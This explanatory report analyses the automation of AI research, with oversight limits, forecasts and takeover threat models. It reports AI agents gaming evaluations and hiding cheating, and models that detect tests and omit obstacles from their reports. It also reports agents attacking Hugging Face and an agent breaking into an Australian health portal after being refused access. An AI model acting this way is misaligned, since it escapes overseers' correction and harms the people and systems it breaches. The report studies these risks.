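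Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, argue that the volume of AI output could overwhelm human oversight long before AI produces anything too advanced for experts to understand. They found that as the output of code in leading open-source AI projects grew, human reviewers wrote fewer comments per line, and far fewer on code from automated accounts. This is consistent with reviewers being overstretched, though cleaner code would also draw fewer comments.

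The evidence from inside the companies is more anecdotal. Bodkin and colleagues quote Daniel Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, who wrote that he barely looks at raw code anymore. Another, pseudonymous OpenAI researcher thought people had still been reading the code one or one and a half model generations earlier.

People who stop doing the work may also lose the ability to judge it. Bodkin and colleagues cite a randomized experiment by Shen and Tamkin with software developers who were learning a new programming library. Using AI impaired the developers' understanding of the concepts and their ability to read and debug code, which are skills a reviewer needs. On average, it did not make them significantly more efficient. Because the developers were learners, the experiment is stronger evidence about whether companies will have good reviewers in the future than about how well experienced reviewers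 do the job now.

AI systems could review what people cannot, but Chan and colleagues call reliable oversight by AI an unsolved problem and say that recent generations of models have become harder to oversee. Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, expects large parts of AI development to become "extremely hard" for people to follow, according to BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026). People would then have to rely on AI to review other AI, even though AI systems can obscure what they are doing.

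Reviewers that pass tests beforehand might still behave differently at work. Gibbs (2026), in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*, reports Christiano's warning that models can notice when someone is testing them and already adjust to what they think the evaluator is looking for. Researchers have proposed methods for supervising systems more capable than their supervisors, but Bodkin and colleagues say there is no documented case of a frontier developer using such methods in production.

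Requiring a person to approve every step might not help either. Conitzer, who works on game theory, compares the approver to a judge deciding on bail after a computer program has labelled the defendant "high-risk". He doubts that a judge would ever go against the label, even though judges know their field well and such programs are fairly simple. He thinks it would be much harder to contradict a superhuman AI that argues its even more capable successor is safe.

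A flaw that nobody catches could pass from one model to the next. If agents write the training data for the next model or grade its answers, their mistakes help shape how it behaves. The flaw could also be deliberate, as in Ord's example of an AI that corrupts its successors. Either way, as Bodkin and colleagues point out, developers may not be able to detect the flaw in the finished model, and removing it would mean retraining the model.

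Flaws might not accumulate in this way. If a flaw makes a model worse at its job, the model's scores fall and the developer has a reason to look for the cause. The flaws most likely to survive are those that leave the scores unchanged or improve them, and Christiano's account of how people could lose control starts with such a flaw.

### Christiano's account of a takeover

Christiano gave the three Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026, speaking for himself, not for OpenAI. He defines an AI takeover as a situation in which AI systems pursue their own goals and decide what happens on Earth the way people do now. Anyone trying to stop them would be as ineffective as a private citizen trying to stop the US military.

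Christiano thinks the motive could come from ordinary training. Developers reward models for high scores, which produces models that pursue high scores, increasingly by cheating, lying and manipulating people. Penalties for cheating do not always stop it, and sometimes teach a model to cheat more cleverly. A developer can penalize only the cheating it detects, so a model that hides its cheating well keeps the reward. Christiano says none of the available fixes is reliable yet.

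OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 to learn more about how their evaluators assessed them, according to El Diario de Sonora's *Miembro de la junta de OpenAI advierte que un accidente de IA* (2026). Christiano thinks the incident followed almost the same course as a takeover attempt would. It differed mainly in that the agents did not treat people as obstacles or aim for complete control. He worries about the same failure in the AI systems of 2028.

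A more capable system might identify people as the greatest threat to its score, because they could discover the cheating and undo it. It would then do better if they were distracted or if it had already tampered with their sources of information. El Diario de Sonora reports a scenario in which such a system takes control of one company, spreads across the internet, absorbs other companies and recruits human allies. Its power compounds until it displaces humanity.

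Christiano sees advantages for AI in hacking, politics and persuasion, drones and robots, and new weapons. AI systems would also have an advantage in numbers. BetaKit reports that he said if progress continues as it has since 2018, the world could have billions of AI systems in four years that outperform the best humans at everything and think far faster.

Switching off AI systems would require many people to agree, and the systems could interfere with that agreement. Gibbs describes Christiano's example of a government that takes drastic action to regain control. An AI system could sow confusion so that ordinary people could not tell whether AI was to blame or a government or technology company was abusing it. Anyone who gave up AI alone would also be at a disadvantage against people who kept using it.

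Christiano considers it reasonably likely that many people would die during a takeover, or soon afterwards if nobody could keep the environment habitable. He says a takeover would end human self-determination even if everyone survived. In Sienicki and Sienicki's terms, his argument is mainly about disempowerment, and an argument for extinction would need more steps.

The snowballing step has the least evidence behind it. In *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi, 2026) finds it sound in principle. If a task is hard enough, taking over the grading is the best way to get a high score, and a system that has done so has a reason to seize more power to protect its position. But he suspects that many people do not believe this, and he lists several ways the outcome could be better. The system might collect its reward and stop seeking more control,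 it might hold back because of the risks, or people might notice the problem while they could still fix it.

The possibility that the system stops expanding once it reaches its goal seems especially important. A system whose only goal is a high score on today's test has no use for a company next year. Christiano's sequence requires a system with goals that last beyond the test, or one that expects people to take its reward away later. The July agents showed that AI systems will break into computers to influence their scores, which is evidence for the early part of the sequence, but not that such systems would keep expanding after they achieved their goals.

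### Whether AI can do the safety research

If AI can speed up research on making models more capable, it could also speed up research on making them safe. Chan and colleagues give this as a reason to doubt the worst outcomes, and some evidence supports the idea that AI can help with safety research. In Anthropic's April 2026 experiment on supervising stronger models, Claude agents found better solutions than human experts had.

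Some people in the field are relying on the hope that AI systems will work out how to control a superintelligence during the intelligence explosion itself. Patel (2026) summarizes Christiano's view of this plan in the podcast interview *Paul Christiano*. Christiano thinks better graders and fewer loopholes in training will help for the next few generations of models, but that no single existing approach has better than even odds of letting people control a superintelligence.

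Alignment research tries to make AI systems act as people intend. Conitzer calls fully automated alignment research "a contradiction in terms". He argues that if people hand over all of this work, building the AI that does it becomes their last piece of alignment research. If that AI is misaligned, people make no later contribution that could correct it. He allows one possible exception, in which the AI faithfully simulates human beings and so keeps getting something like human input, but nobody can do that today. A less faithful simulation would rest on a learned model of people, which might itself be wrong.

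He also doubts that people can specify the job properly in advance. In the past two years, leading models have failed in several new ways that he is not sure anyone clearly anticipated. If companies are going to start RSI anyway, he thinks automated safety research is better than nothing, but he calls relying on it a "Hail Mary". He has the impression that even its enthusiasts do not feel ready for RSI today.

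Conitzer objects only to full automation and favours getting some help from AI. If people judge the results between generations, they can still correct a mistake in the AI they started with. But there would again be too few reviewers, because safety research would also pile up faster than people could check it. Safety research may also be harder to check, because an agent can't demonstrate that its method will keep a much more capable successor under control until that successor exists, whereas it can prove that it has made training faster by timing it.

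AI could therefore help greatly with safety problems whose solutions are easy to test, such as finding security holes or catching known kinds of cheating, but it is less useful for deciding whether to trust the next model. Relative speed also matters. If AI makes safety research five times as fast but model improvement ten times as fast, researchers will have done half as much safety work by the time models reach a given level of capability as they would have without AI.

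### One group ahead of everyone else

An intelligence explosion could end badly even if every AI system did exactly what its operators told it to. Chan and colleagues argue that the existing checks between states, between companies and between branches of government work only while no one can vastly "out-think and out-execute" the others.

Within a country, someone who wants to seize power illegally needs soldiers, police officers and officials to cooperate, and some of them may refuse. If AI systems did most of these people's work, far fewer people would have to agree. Chan and colleagues expect this danger to develop in the longer run, as governments automate key functions. A company or faction with secret access to the best models might act sooner, for example by using them to persuade important decision-makers. Between countries, a modest military lead could become decisive, for example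 in cyberspace.

Making AI more obedient would reduce the risk of an AI takeover, but it could make it easier for people to seize power. A perfectly obedient AI would carry out unlawful orders that a human official could refuse. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments could be required to use only AI systems that follow the law. This would restore part of the check that officials provide, as long as the people in power could not remove the requirement.

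It is uncertain whether any lead would be large or long enough to turn into lasting power. Chan and colleagues think the spread of knowledge could help preserve checks on power. They cite an estimate from May 2026 that open-weight models, which anyone can download, are about four months behind the best closed ones. That is a small lead at today's pace. But if AI progress became ten times as fast and the gap remained four months, the lead would equal more than three years of progress at today's pace. The laggards might also speed up, but only if they had models that could do the research, and the leader could keep its best models for internal use.

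Institutions also change slowly. An army that wants new weapons still has to build them, and a ministry cannot replace its staff with AI overnight. Courts, legislatures and rival states might notice and object in the meantime. This is a fairly strong reason to doubt that anyone could suddenly seize power through robots or automated bureaucracies. It is a weaker reason to doubt the threat of an attack on computer networks or a secret campaign of persuasion, which need few new factories and little adoption by anyone else. In areas where defence has the advantage over attack, more capable AI could even make relations between states more stable.

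When more people have a capable model, it is harder for one of them to dominate the others, but it is more likely that somebody will use a model to make a virus. Restricting the most capable models to a few people reduces the risk of a virus but increases the risk of domination.

### What people imagine when they discuss the risk

In October 2026 Conitzer attended an event held by FAR.AI, an AI safety non-profit, where his working group had to list the conditions under which it would make sense to go ahead with RSI. One person declined to take part because he could not imagine any reasonable list. The others filled a spreadsheet with conditions, some concrete, such as reducing vulnerabilities to hacking, and others ambitious, such as a deep understanding of how to align more advanced AI with the good of humanity. One participant, who Conitzer does not think was joking, also wanted to make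 sure that the AI would not take over most of the universe by sending out space probes.

He believes the lists diverged because people had different events in mind. Leaving aside the possibility that RSI simply fizzles out, he distinguishes three levels of outcome:

- **Far stronger digital systems.** AI resembles today's but is much better at tasks such as hacking and proving theorems. It affects the physical world only through the kinds of connections that already exist.
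- **Systems that act on the physical world.** AI runs factories that make robots, uses the robots to build more factories, and perhaps launches space probes. People can still follow its reasoning.
- **Systems that people cannot understand.** AI thinks about the world in such different terms that people see everything changing without grasping what is happening. Even if it wanted their opinion, they could not give a useful one. Conitzer compares this to asking a dog whether the household should move to Japan or to Turkey.

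Anthropic's remarks about slow drug trials and fixed election dates do not seem to Conitzer to describe AI at the incomprehensible level, and perhaps not even at the physical level. Christiano's takeover scenario, with its drones, robots and human allies, mostly belongs to the physical level, since people could understand each move even if they could not prevent it. Conitzer finds hints of the incomprehensible level in a takeover story by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, in which an AI comes to think in a language whose content differs from ours and so evades safeguards meant to detect bad thoughts.

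The argument from slow factories and supply chains is most relevant to the physical level. Such limits would barely constrain purely digital systems, though these could do less damage directly. The argument is hard to assess at the incomprehensible level, because our idea of what takes a long time depends on the methods we know. Such an AI would not necessarily need robots, either. Conitzer mentions the 1997 film *Contact*, in which people decide to build a machine from plans sent by aliens, even though they do not understand the science.

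Conitzer questions the view, held by some, that AI of this kind is impossible because human intelligence is universal, meaning that we can eventually understand anything, even if slowly. He suggests that quantum physics may already be at the limit of what people can grasp intuitively, and that someone can predict a result without seeing what could be done with it. For example, an alien with poor intuitions about mechanics might correctly predict the outcome of every experiment but never think of the wheel.

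Conitzer does not know how one would show that one level is more likely than another, and he is not sure that anyone has thought about it much. This makes it difficult to say when society would be ready. Better computer security, including for automated laboratories, would be a sensible way to prepare for stronger digital systems, but it would do little about AI that builds its own factories. He would want a clearer idea of what to expect before anyone starts recursive self-improvement.

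## How close the loop is and how likely experts think catastrophe is

Most public data on the automation of AI research comes from the companies that are automating it. Anthropic rates its research tasks by how much of each one AI does, using a scale developed by Epoch AI. Claude "leads" a task when it completes most of the work from a high-level request, while a person supervises, corrects it and approves the result. Bodkin and colleagues report that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's research and development work in August 2026 and at least collaborated with people on more than 90%. In February it had led less than 1%, according to the business magazine Inc. Russia.

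This is a rapid change, but the index measures who does the work, not how fast it gets done. Suppose people lead all of a company's 100 research tasks in a month. The company then gives AI 35 small jobs that nobody would have bothered with before. AI now leads 35 of 135 tasks, or 26%, while people do as much as they did before. Anthropic also used its own models to make the ratings. Bodkin and colleagues point out that a person can supervise and approve a task of this kind without understanding it.

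In August, OpenAI's research organization used 3.1 workdays of agent time for every day a person worked, according to therandomarchivist's *2027*, a blog post that collects recent results. According to a later figure in Inc. Russia, the average OpenAI researcher now directs almost six eight-hour days of agent work each day, up from about half a day at the start of the year. At the prices OpenAI charges its customers, the agents' work in September would have cost about twice what the company paid its researchers, excluding their shares. But an hour of agent time isn't necessarily worth an hour of a person's time. When OpenAI announced in September that it had an "automated research intern", it also reported that people had to step in during more than half of the successful tasks that lasted four to eight hours.

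Google has published less. Koray Kavukcuoglu, who heads Google DeepMind, credited RSI with part of the recent improvement in the company's Gemini models but gave no figures, according to unwire.hk's *AI 自我改進帶動 Gemini 能力躍升 Google DeepMind 主管稱仍須保留人類監督* (2026). Google co-founder Sergey Brin said in October that the company was "starting to get onto that RSI treadmill" and that researchers and models were working together on the next models. Both men seem to use the term in Ord's broad sense, in which people may still do much of the work.

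### From more code to faster progress

In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code per person per day as they had in 2021–2024. Anthropic calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", The Decoder reports. In March, the median estimate among 130 employees was that the model Mythos Preview had increased their output fourfold. The company thinks the true number is somewhat lower.

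There is good reason to discount such answers. METR (2026) cites evidence that people overestimated how much time AI saved them on tasks by an average of 40 percentage points. With an error that large, someone who believes AI cut a ten-hour job to eight hours actually spent twelve. METR adds that surveys have tended to show larger gains than experiments, though how much larger is hard to say. It still thinks surveys are useful because they are cheap and easy for companies to run.

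Thomas Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, based his estimate on the code instead. He assumed each line was as good and concise as before, then applied several standard economic models of how coding combines with the rest of research. All of them implied that coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's total output at Anthropic. Some of his colleagues disagree. His assumption about quality is also doubtful, since Anthropic judged Claude's code somewhat worse than human code as recently as late 2025.

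Doubling researchers' output need not double the rate at which models improve, because experiments still need compute and training runs still take time. METR has tried to measure that rate. According to therandomarchivist, Anthropic gave METR unusually extensive access to its research organization, and in November METR estimated that the company's models were improving 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI, though with less confidence. If that is right, AI alone sped up progress by a factor of about 1.7.

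| Measure at Anthropic | Increase | Who estimated it |
|---|---|---|
| Code merged per person per day | 8 times | Anthropic |
| Employees' output, in their own opinion | 4 times | 130 employees |
| A researcher's total output, inferred from the code | more than 2 times | Kwa |
| Speed at which models improve | 1.9 times | METR |

These figures cover different periods, so they are not steps in one calculation. But the gain looks smaller the closer the measure is to actual progress, so quoting only the first row would be misleading.

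Anthropic had earlier found no sustained doubling of its pace. That is compatible with METR's estimate of 1.9 times the old speed, which could easily be too high or too low. At that speed, a year of progress takes a little over six months. This is a large change for one company, but it falls well short of an intelligence explosion as Chan and colleagues use the term.

### Doing research and choosing it

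In November 2026 OpenAI rated its model Astra "High" for AI self-improvement. No earlier model that OpenAI released to the public had reached that threshold. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), quoted by thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, also covers a second model, Sol, which the company determined does not meet it.

Under the levels OpenAI defined in April 2025, a model rated High is as useful as giving every researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with how researchers worked in 2024. Fully automated research belonged to the next level, Critical. A model can therefore be rated High while people still choose the questions and judge the answers.

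In one of the tests, Astra rewrote the training process for a small language model and cut training time by an average of 43%, compared with 15% for Sol. In RSI Arena, a test published in October, ten frontier agents each received a budget for experiments and a base model, which can continue a text but does not reliably follow instructions. All ten agents turned the base model into a working assistant. GPT-6 Astra did best, closing a median of 76% of the gap between the base model and a reference assistant.

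Test results may become less informative as models improve. OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of knowing when it was being tested than GPT-6 Astra did, and that both new models were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. A model that deliberately did badly in a test would seem less capable than it was, while one that hid obstacles could make a research project seem to be going better than it was.

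In all these tests, people had already decided what the agents should achieve. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026) gave agents more freedom by having them work on the research questions of two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had written the original papers rejected both of the agents' papers. Two cases are very few, and the researchers may have been hard to please because the questions were their own. Still, the result suggests that in mid-2026 agents were much better at carrying out research than at producing something researchers would accept.

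TasteVal, a benchmark of research judgement, gives two very different estimates of how quickly AI agents are improving. Performance has recently doubled about every three months on a measure based on the compute that experiments use. It doubles every 14.6 months on a stricter measure, the quality of the final result on a fixed budget. Over two years, the faster rate would bring a 256-fold improvement and the slower one about a threefold improvement. Whether research judgement will soon stop being an obstacle depends heavily on which measure is closer to what a laboratory needs.

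### What outsiders can check

In *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, a 2026 paper for the American research organization RAND, Sarma, Steratore and colleagues found no systematic reporting on how much research AI does, how much compute goes to AI-directed experiments, or how much of the improvement in models comes from AI's own ideas. They also found that none of the systems that companies have disclosed sets its own research agenda or designs its own successors.

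The figures from Anthropic and OpenAI partly fill the first of these gaps, but 26% of tasks at one company isn't comparable to six days of agent time at the other. The most useful data would probably be on whether research ideas come from people or models. If people still thought of the experiments, the pace of research would depend on how many good ideas they had, even if a model wrote all the code.

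Outsiders have also criticized what companies do publish. METR (2026) did not think that Anthropic's February 2026 risk report adequately supported its conclusion about automated research. The report relied partly on a survey of how staff used the model, which METR considered weak evidence about the overall risk because of its sample size, the framing of its questions and the difficulty of getting calibrated answers. METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that research could accelerate substantially before it was fully automated. Nine months later, METR's own estimate from inside the company suggested that such an acceleration had begun.

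The most official assessment so far comes from Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models. It gave the assessment in a letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham dated 29 November, which his office published the next day (AI Security Institute, 2026). The institute wrote that self-improvement without human involvement "has come a lot closer in recent months", according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. It believes, though it remains "highly uncertain", that on the current course AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. It also sees no reliable evidence that today's safety techniques would be adequate for substantially more capable systems.

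Inc. Russia reports that the institute thinks AI could speed up its own development considerably as early as 2027, but does not claim to know when this will happen or by how much. Compute or fresh training data could run short, and models still have trouble interpreting ambiguous results. The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer*, published the same day as the letter, says that people still set research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue.

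Burnham used stronger language, saying in 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* that the world "is approaching a dangerous tipping point". The institute's wording is a better guide to the evidence. The institute has tested frontier models for three years and doesn't sell any, which makes it more credible than the companies. But it acknowledges that it relies largely on the companies' internal assessments for the share of research that AI does. Its letter is therefore an informed opinion about Anthropic's and OpenAI's figures, not independent confirmation of them.

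### Three questions that people run together

These measurements don't give a probability of catastrophe. One can estimate it by multiplying three probabilities: that AI research will be fully automated, that progress would explode if that happened, and that such an explosion would end in catastrophe.

In a hypothetical example, one person thinks full automation is 80% likely, an intelligence explosion is 50% likely if that happens, and catastrophe is 30% likely after an explosion. Another person puts the same steps at 30%, 10% and 5%.

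0.8 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 12%

0.3 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.15%

The first person's total is 80 times the second's, though their answers to any one question differ by at most a factor of six. If the second person read the latest figures from Anthropic and came to agree that full automation was 80% likely, their total would rise to only 0.4%. So evidence about automation, the kind companies and evaluators are now collecting, can resolve only part of a disagreement about catastrophe.

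Even a low total probability can be cause for concern. If the catastrophe killed everyone alive, a 0.15% chance of it would mean about 12 million expected deaths.

The multiplication leaves out catastrophes that don't require an intelligence explosion, so anyone estimating the total risk from AI has to add those. They also have to give a date, because full automation by 2028 is a very different forecast from full automation by 2100, and people who call full automation "likely" often don't say by when.

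### What 25 researchers told their interviewers

Field and colleagues' interviews offer more detail than a survey about why researchers hold their views. Of the 182 people invited, 25 agreed to take part. Seven worked at frontier companies and four had done so before. Nine were academics, from PhD students to professors, and five came from other companies or non-profits.

According to the study's abstract, 20 of the 25 participants identified the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Bodkin and colleagues instead count 14 who ranked it as a serious or primary risk, using a figure in the same study that sorts participants by how much priority they gave the risk.

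The two counts come from different classifications of the same interviews. The 20 are people who named this risk among the worst, and the 14 are those whose overall position fell into the upper categories of the figure. For the figures, the team had Claude read each transcript and assign the speaker a position or answer "unsure", while a researcher identified the broader themes by hand. The study includes no explanation for the six-person difference, and the wording does little to explain it, since the larger group's description, "one of the most severe", sounds more demanding than "serious". It seems safest to say that a majority of the participants were seriously worried, and that the size of the majority depends on who classifies the answers.

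A bigger problem is how the participants were recruited. Field and colleagues found seven by searching for papers on terms such as "recursive self-improvement" and "intelligence explosion", and eight through workshops on related subjects. The other ten came through recommendations from earlier participants and contacts from MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers that also funded the study. People who write about a risk, or know others who do, are more likely than their colleagues to think it important. Most of those invited did not take part, so the share of invitees who hold the concern could be anywhere from 11%, if only the 20 participants who expressed it do, to 97%, if everyone who did not take part also does. The researchers deliberately included people with contrary views, and they do not claim to have found a consensus in the field.

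In the interviews, researchers at frontier companies mostly saw a clear path to automated research through gradual improvement, while academics more often saw major obstacles that would take conceptual breakthroughs to overcome.

Each side had an explanation for the other's view. One researcher with company experience said people inside the laboratories remember the objections from two and four years ago, which "just turned out to be false". An academic said anyone who raises an intelligence explosion at a university risks "being derided for being a bit of a crackpot". Sceptics pointed out that companies have investors to impress, and several participants noted that people who already believe in rapid progress are more likely to join such companies.

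These explanations are all plausible, so a researcher's employer is poor evidence of who is right. Company researchers see new models earlier, but they also work among people who chose the job because they expected it to matter. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among people who reached the same view separately. The division may also have changed since the interviews, which took place before nearly all of the 2026 measurements.

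A professor from China told the interviewers that when he raises the subject on the Chinese social network Weibo, people "don't think it's possible". He also said Chinese AI companies are mainly interested in applications that make money. A few participants with European connections described more scepticism in Europe than in Silicon Valley. Field and colleagues call the international evidence speculative because it comes from so few people.

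### Dates and odds

Recent forecasts mostly concern full automation, and several have moved to 2027. In May 2026, Anthropic's Jack Clark estimated the chance that an AI system would build its successor with no human involvement at about 30% by 2027 and roughly 60% by the end of 2028. He had worried that AI might become excellent at coding without learning which experiments were worth running. therandomarchivist reports that in October, after seeing results from TasteVal, he changed his most likely year from 2028 to 2027.

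On 10 November, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, reported that all six of its researchers now think a superhuman AI researcher is likely to arrive in 2027 unless people deliberately slow development. They define this as an AI that can do all the coding and has research judgement comparable to the best human AI researcher's. One of their extrapolations, which assumes that the recent pace continues, gives a 65% chance that one arrives by the end of 2027, with July 2027 as the median date. The other 35% covers later arrival and the possibility that one never arrives.

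The group changed its forecast mainly because of METR's estimate for Anthropic. This is reasonable, but it makes the forecast less independent than it looks. The estimate covers only one company, and its confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8. If the true figure is near the lower end, or if Anthropic is unusual, the group had much less reason to move the date.

Company leaders have made similar predictions. In late November Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, predicted that AI could automate research and improve itself, according to Ta Nea's *Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* (2026). Some companies have also begun to act on these predictions. Anthropic announced that it would wait two weeks before using any new advanced model to help build its successors, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had proposed 60 to 90 days. A company that only wanted attention would have little reason to delay its own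 research, though two weeks is fairly short.

An older and much larger survey, of people who did not come to the subject through an interest in self-improvement, produced quite different answers. In late 2023, the research group AI Impacts questioned 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports their combined forecast of a 50% chance that machines will outperform people at every task by 2047. That is harder than automating AI research, so it should happen later, but probably not 20 years later if the AI Futures Project is right about what follows once AI research is automated.

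The same survey asked about an argument, much like Good's, that technological progress could become more than ten times as fast within five years if AI does nearly all research and development. A majority of respondents gave this argument at least a roughly even chance of being broadly correct. Depending on how the question was worded, between 38% and 51% put the chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction at 10% or more.

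The respondents answered before agents did any significant share of AI research, so their predicted dates are probably outdated. Their views about extinction are less clearly outdated, because little of the evidence since then bears directly on that risk. Knowing how to build AI also does not make someone good at predicting its effects on the world.

Christiano has stated the highest odds. He told an audience in Toronto that the risk of an AI takeover is high within three years and meaningful within six to twelve months. He thought the chance of a takeover would be "something like a coin flip" if people built AI as quickly and easily as they could. He hopes the real probability is much lower because people will not develop AI in the fastest way, but he still considers it exceptionally high under realistic policies.

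People who quote his coin-flip estimate tend to leave out the condition, which makes the claim much stronger than the one he made. He also warned against reading too much into any number, saying that every figure is a subjective opinion because there is no quantitative model of a takeover and no set of similar past events from which to calculate a frequency.

If all the risk came through automation, explosion and catastrophe in turn, a 50% overall risk would require each step to be at least 50% likely, and the three would have to average about 79%. Christiano does not need to be that confident, because the takeover he describes could also happen without an intelligence explosion. But his estimate does imply that, on the fastest path, people's precautions would fail about as often as they worked.

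### Where the sceptics disagree

Some researchers doubt that anything like today's methods will fully automate AI research. Yann LeCun, who won a Turing Award with Bengio, has argued for years that language models will not lead to human-level intelligence, because they learn mainly from text and do not acquire a good model of the physical world. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has long argued that such systems are unreliable on problems unlike those in their training data.

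LeCun's objection may matter less for AI research than for most other jobs. Much of the work is writing code and running experiments that a computer can score, and a system could do that without understanding how physical objects behave. Marcus's objection seems more relevant, because a new research question is by definition unlike the old ones.

A PhD student whom Field and colleagues interviewed similarly said that most research ideas are mediocre and a few are extremely valuable, while models tend to learn what is typical of their data. Fifteen participants distinguished between having ideas and carrying them out, and often expected having ideas to be harder to automate. Two thought that having ideas was easy and that the difficulty was telling good ones from bad, which even experts with decades of experience struggle to do.

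Evidence can reduce this disagreement. One participant from a large technology company said they might agree that an intelligence explosion was getting closer if models got better at judging research ideas, especially in fields the models had not trained on. TasteVal now offers some evidence of such improvement, although scores on its stricter measure are improving slowly. Another participant suggested watching for an AI system that could train a medium-sized model almost entirely by itself, even unreliably. The agents in RSI Arena did part of this, but they started from a base model that someone else had trained.

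Other sceptics accept that AI will do the research but doubt that progress would then explode. Participants in 16 of the 25 interviews expressed some scepticism about explosive growth on technical grounds. Compute came up as a possible limit in 11 interviews and data in five. One researcher at a frontier company thought self-improvement was already happening gradually, and rejected the idea that somebody will one day try it and get it working.

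Many of the participants who doubted an explosion were still worried. If 20 participants named automated research among the most severe risks and 16 doubted an explosion, at least 11 must have done both. If only 14 named it, the overlap was still at least five. Seventeen participants feared that AI would develop faster than institutions and human understanding could adapt, which could happen without an explosion if progress merely sped up.

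The existing data are not enough to determine who is right about an explosion. Estimates of r fall on both sides of 1, and Cunningham and colleagues' rough calculation put the feedback somewhat below the self-sustaining level. METR's figure of 1.9 is consistent with either a single jump that levels off or the start of something much faster. Another measurement at the same company in 2027 would be more informative. If the figure were still about two despite better models, that would strengthen the sceptics' case, but they would find it hard to explain a rise to four without a matching increase in chips or staff.

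The last disagreement, about whether an intelligence explosion would be catastrophic, has the least evidence behind it. Clark and the AI Futures Project have given dates for automated research, not odds of disaster, and the AI Security Institute gave no probability. A person could accept July 2027 as the date for a superhuman AI researcher and still think that a 50% chance of catastrophe is far too high an estimate. Someone who thinks, with Narayanan and Kapoor, that society adopts AI slowly can accept that laboratories will speed up and still expect time to correct mistakes. Christiano's critics mostly question whether a system that cheats for a high score would go on to seize power. More measurements of how much code Claude writes would not help resolve either question.

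## How the danger crosses borders

Forecasts of automated research mostly concern a handful of companies, nearly all of them American. A failure at one of them could harm people in other countries in four ways. An agent running on its developer's machines could break into foreign computers over the internet. A model could copy itself to machines that its developer does not control. People could steal, release or imitate a model, so that it or a similar model runs in other countries. Or AI could help someone cause physical harm that spreads by itself, such as an epidemic.

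Agents broke into outside computers several times in 2026, without doing much damage. The evidence on the other routes is less direct. It comes from controlled tests, measurements of how quickly developers catch up with each other, and past epidemics.

### An American agent on an Australian server

In June 2026 OpenAI tested an internal agent that lacked the usual safeguards of its public models. OpenAI asked the agent how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in the Australian state of Victoria. The agent was supposed to find published statistics, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI’s AI accessed government files, and its disclosure email was weirdly cheerful*.

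Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives a timeline based on almost 100 pages of messages that a minister tabled in parliament in November. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then turned to a statistics portal belonging to Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. When the portal denied it access on 18 June US time, before dawn on 19 June in Australia, the agent found a way in and read both public and non-public files.

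The damage was slight. The agent saw aggregate health statistics and internal file names and left a small test file on the server. OpenAI found no evidence that it had opened patient records. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the direct implications "minor" but the incident "completely unacceptable".

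It took three months for the news to reach him:

| Period in 2026 | Length | Who knew | Who could have done something |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 June to 11 August | 54 days | nobody | OpenAI could have stopped the agent and Australia could have closed the portal, if either had known |
| 11 August to 10 September | 30 days | OpenAI | OpenAI could restrict its agents, but only Australia could repair the portal |
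| 10 to 19 September | 9 days | OpenAI and, from the 11th, security staff at Services Australia | Services Australia |

OpenAI found the June break-in while reviewing "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". It had started the review because its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. Without that attack, the break-in might have remained unknown. Australia's systems had missed it, and Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Albanese wanted investigators to find out why.

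The 30 days in the middle row are the hardest to excuse. During that time, OpenAI knew about a hole in a government server that it could not repair, and the people who could repair it did not know. Anyone else who found the hole could have used it. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* quotes Home Affairs Minister Tony Burke as saying that the time between detecting a vulnerability and exploiting it has fallen from about two and a half years to about ten hours. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that OpenAI attributed its delay to "validating and investigating the facts" but later conceded that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles had met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about a week before the company told his government anything.

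OpenAI eventually reported the break-in by emailing an address where the public can report security flaws. Services Australia's staff checked that inbox once a day and first saw the message almost 36 hours later. They told the Australian Signals Directorate, the national cyber-intelligence agency, on 15 September, according to TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'*. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of the incident four days after that, so the last nine days of the delay were on Australia's side.

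The government also had to rely on OpenAI for facts about Australian computers. In September Marles said that the agents' contacts with three other government sites appeared "entirely normal" and involved only public information. But OpenAI later said that its agents had retrieved configuration information from a Victorian health reporting system, and that one researching wildfires had worked out non-public details of a database in New South Wales. The tabled messages show that government staff worried OpenAI might announce the Medicare breach before they were ready to.

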